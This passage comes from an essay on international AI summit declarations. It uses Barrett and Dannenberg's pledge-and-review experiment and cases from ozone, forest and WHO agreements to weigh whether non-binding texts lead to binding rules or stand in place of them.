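The experiment suggests that a summit on a new risk may achieve more by narrowing the uncertainty about where danger begins than by giving stronger warnings about how bad it would be. The ministers in Seoul attempted something like this when they asked for proposals on severe AI risks. But a threshold that officials choose lacks the force of a natural one, because crossing it does not automatically bring disaster. The ozone negotiators did not know of a precise danger point either, but penalties and payments, which the experiment left out, helped them agree on controls.

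### Whether reviewing pledges changes what people give

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change lets each country choose its own target and then reviews the results. The Seoul commitments on AI similarly let companies write their own standards, but without official review. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested what review adds. They recruited 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into 39 groups of five.

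Each player received 5 black chips worth €0.10 each, 15 red chips worth €1 each, and €19 that could not be contributed. Each contributed chip again paid every player €0.05. A group that gave 50 chips or fewer was certain to trigger a catastrophe costing each member €20. Above 50, the risk fell steadily, reaching zero when the group gave all 100 chips. If all five players gave all their chips, each ended with €24, compared with €14.50 if they all gave nothing. But in the range where the risk was falling, a €1 red chip returned only €0.45 on average to the person who gave it.

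The players first proposed targets for the group, and the median proposal was adopted. They then pledged individual amounts and contributed in two stages. The target and pledges were not binding, but every player saw all the choices. In three of the four versions, players also graded each other on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). They did this after the pledges, between the two contributions, or at the end, depending on the version.

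In every version, average contributions fell short of pledges, which fell short of targets. Reviews had a clearer effect on targets and pledges than on contributions. Grading at the end worked best: contributions were 19 per cent higher than without review, and the average risk of catastrophe was 62 per cent instead of 84. With only ten groups in each of these two versions, the difference in contributions fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.112). The other two reviews had no detectable effect on contributions.

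The groups differed far more from each other than the versions did.

| Total contributed by the group | Groups | Average target | Average total pledged | First-stage free riders per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 chips or more | 11 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 0.09 |
| Between 50 and 75 | 22 | 91.4 | 84.6 | 0.41 |
| 50 or fewer | 6 | 85.3 | 74.5 | 1.66 |

One or two free riders, meaning players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, nearly always ruined the result, because others responded by giving less in the second stage. Players noticed the free riding, as their grades show. A high pledge earned a better grade when players graded before any contributions, but a worse one for any given contribution when they graded at the end, presumably because it exposed a broken promise. Disapproval did little to change what people gave.

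Barrett and Dannenberg are careful about comparing the students to governments. The students played once, for at most €38.50, and knew exactly what everyone gave. Governments meet repeatedly, answer to voters and care about their reputations, so review could work better among them. But cooperation is also harder for governments, because they state their climate pledges in ways that are difficult to compare, many more than five countries have to take part, and polluting industries can move to countries that do less. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how much a real review will achieve, but better evidence that embarrassment among peers is a weak deterrent to free riding. Similarly, the FSB's peer reviews did not prevent the slowdown in bank regulation.

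Pledges can do more if they take effect together. In Bård Harstad's model of pledge-and-review bargaining, each party proposes its own contribution and everyone must then accept the whole set. In a laboratory test, a simplified version of this procedure made groups more efficient in every setting, even where the theory predicted no benefit, possibly because people who cooperate only when others do could test their partners without risk. The ozone treaty's rule for when it would take effect offered governments a similar assurance.

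### Declarations as first steps

The case for declarations is that people need shared terms and expectations before they can accept rules. Governments that have agreed on what counts as a severe risk can later negotiate how to control it. A public text also gives officials and campaigners something to quote at their own governments. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights imposed no legal duties, but in 1966 the United Nations turned most of it into two binding treaties, with committees to examine members' reports.

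The 2016 experiment gives this view some support. Groups with low pledges and low expectations tended to contribute little, while only some of those with high pledges contributed a lot. High pledges seem to have been necessary for large contributions, but not sufficient. Poirier and Hoffman also report that studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force, and suggest that persuasion during negotiations may matter more than the later legal process. Governments may also sign when they are about to act anyway, which would produce the same pattern.

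Other texts have led to very little. In 2010 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from poorer countries. Researchers interviewed informed people in four high-income countries after eleven months and again after four years. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports that most saw no significant change in policy or regulation resulting from the code at either point. Interviews can miss slow changes in attitudes, but four years is a long time for a first step to have so little visible effect.

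A non-binding text can also take the place of a stronger one. Several governments wanted a forest convention at the 1992 Earth Summit but got the non-binding Forest Principles instead. In 2007, the United Nations adopted another non-binding text on forests. This does not prove that the Principles prevented a treaty, because the countries that opposed one in 1992 might have blocked it even without them.

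Researchers would need to look at what happened to the unfinished work to tell whether a declaration was a first step towards a mechanism or a substitute for one. If it was a first step, the next meeting should return to its open questions, and people with authority should start using its terms in laws, budgets or licences. Legislators took up the idea of safety frameworks from the Seoul pledges, which meets the second condition. But the Paris statement did not take up the Seoul ministers' request for proposals on severe risks, so that request does not meet the first.

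If declarations substitute for stronger measures, governments should cite them as a reason to reject those measures, and pressure for rules should fall after governments sign. Researchers could check parliamentary debates and count related bills before and after a summit. They could also compare countries that signed with similar ones that were not invited, which would reduce the selection problem because the host chose the guests. Bletchley allows one such comparison, although the British government chose several of the 27 countries because they mattered to AI. The most direct evidence would be early drafts showing which proposals negotiators gave up in exchange for the final text, but governments rarely publish those.
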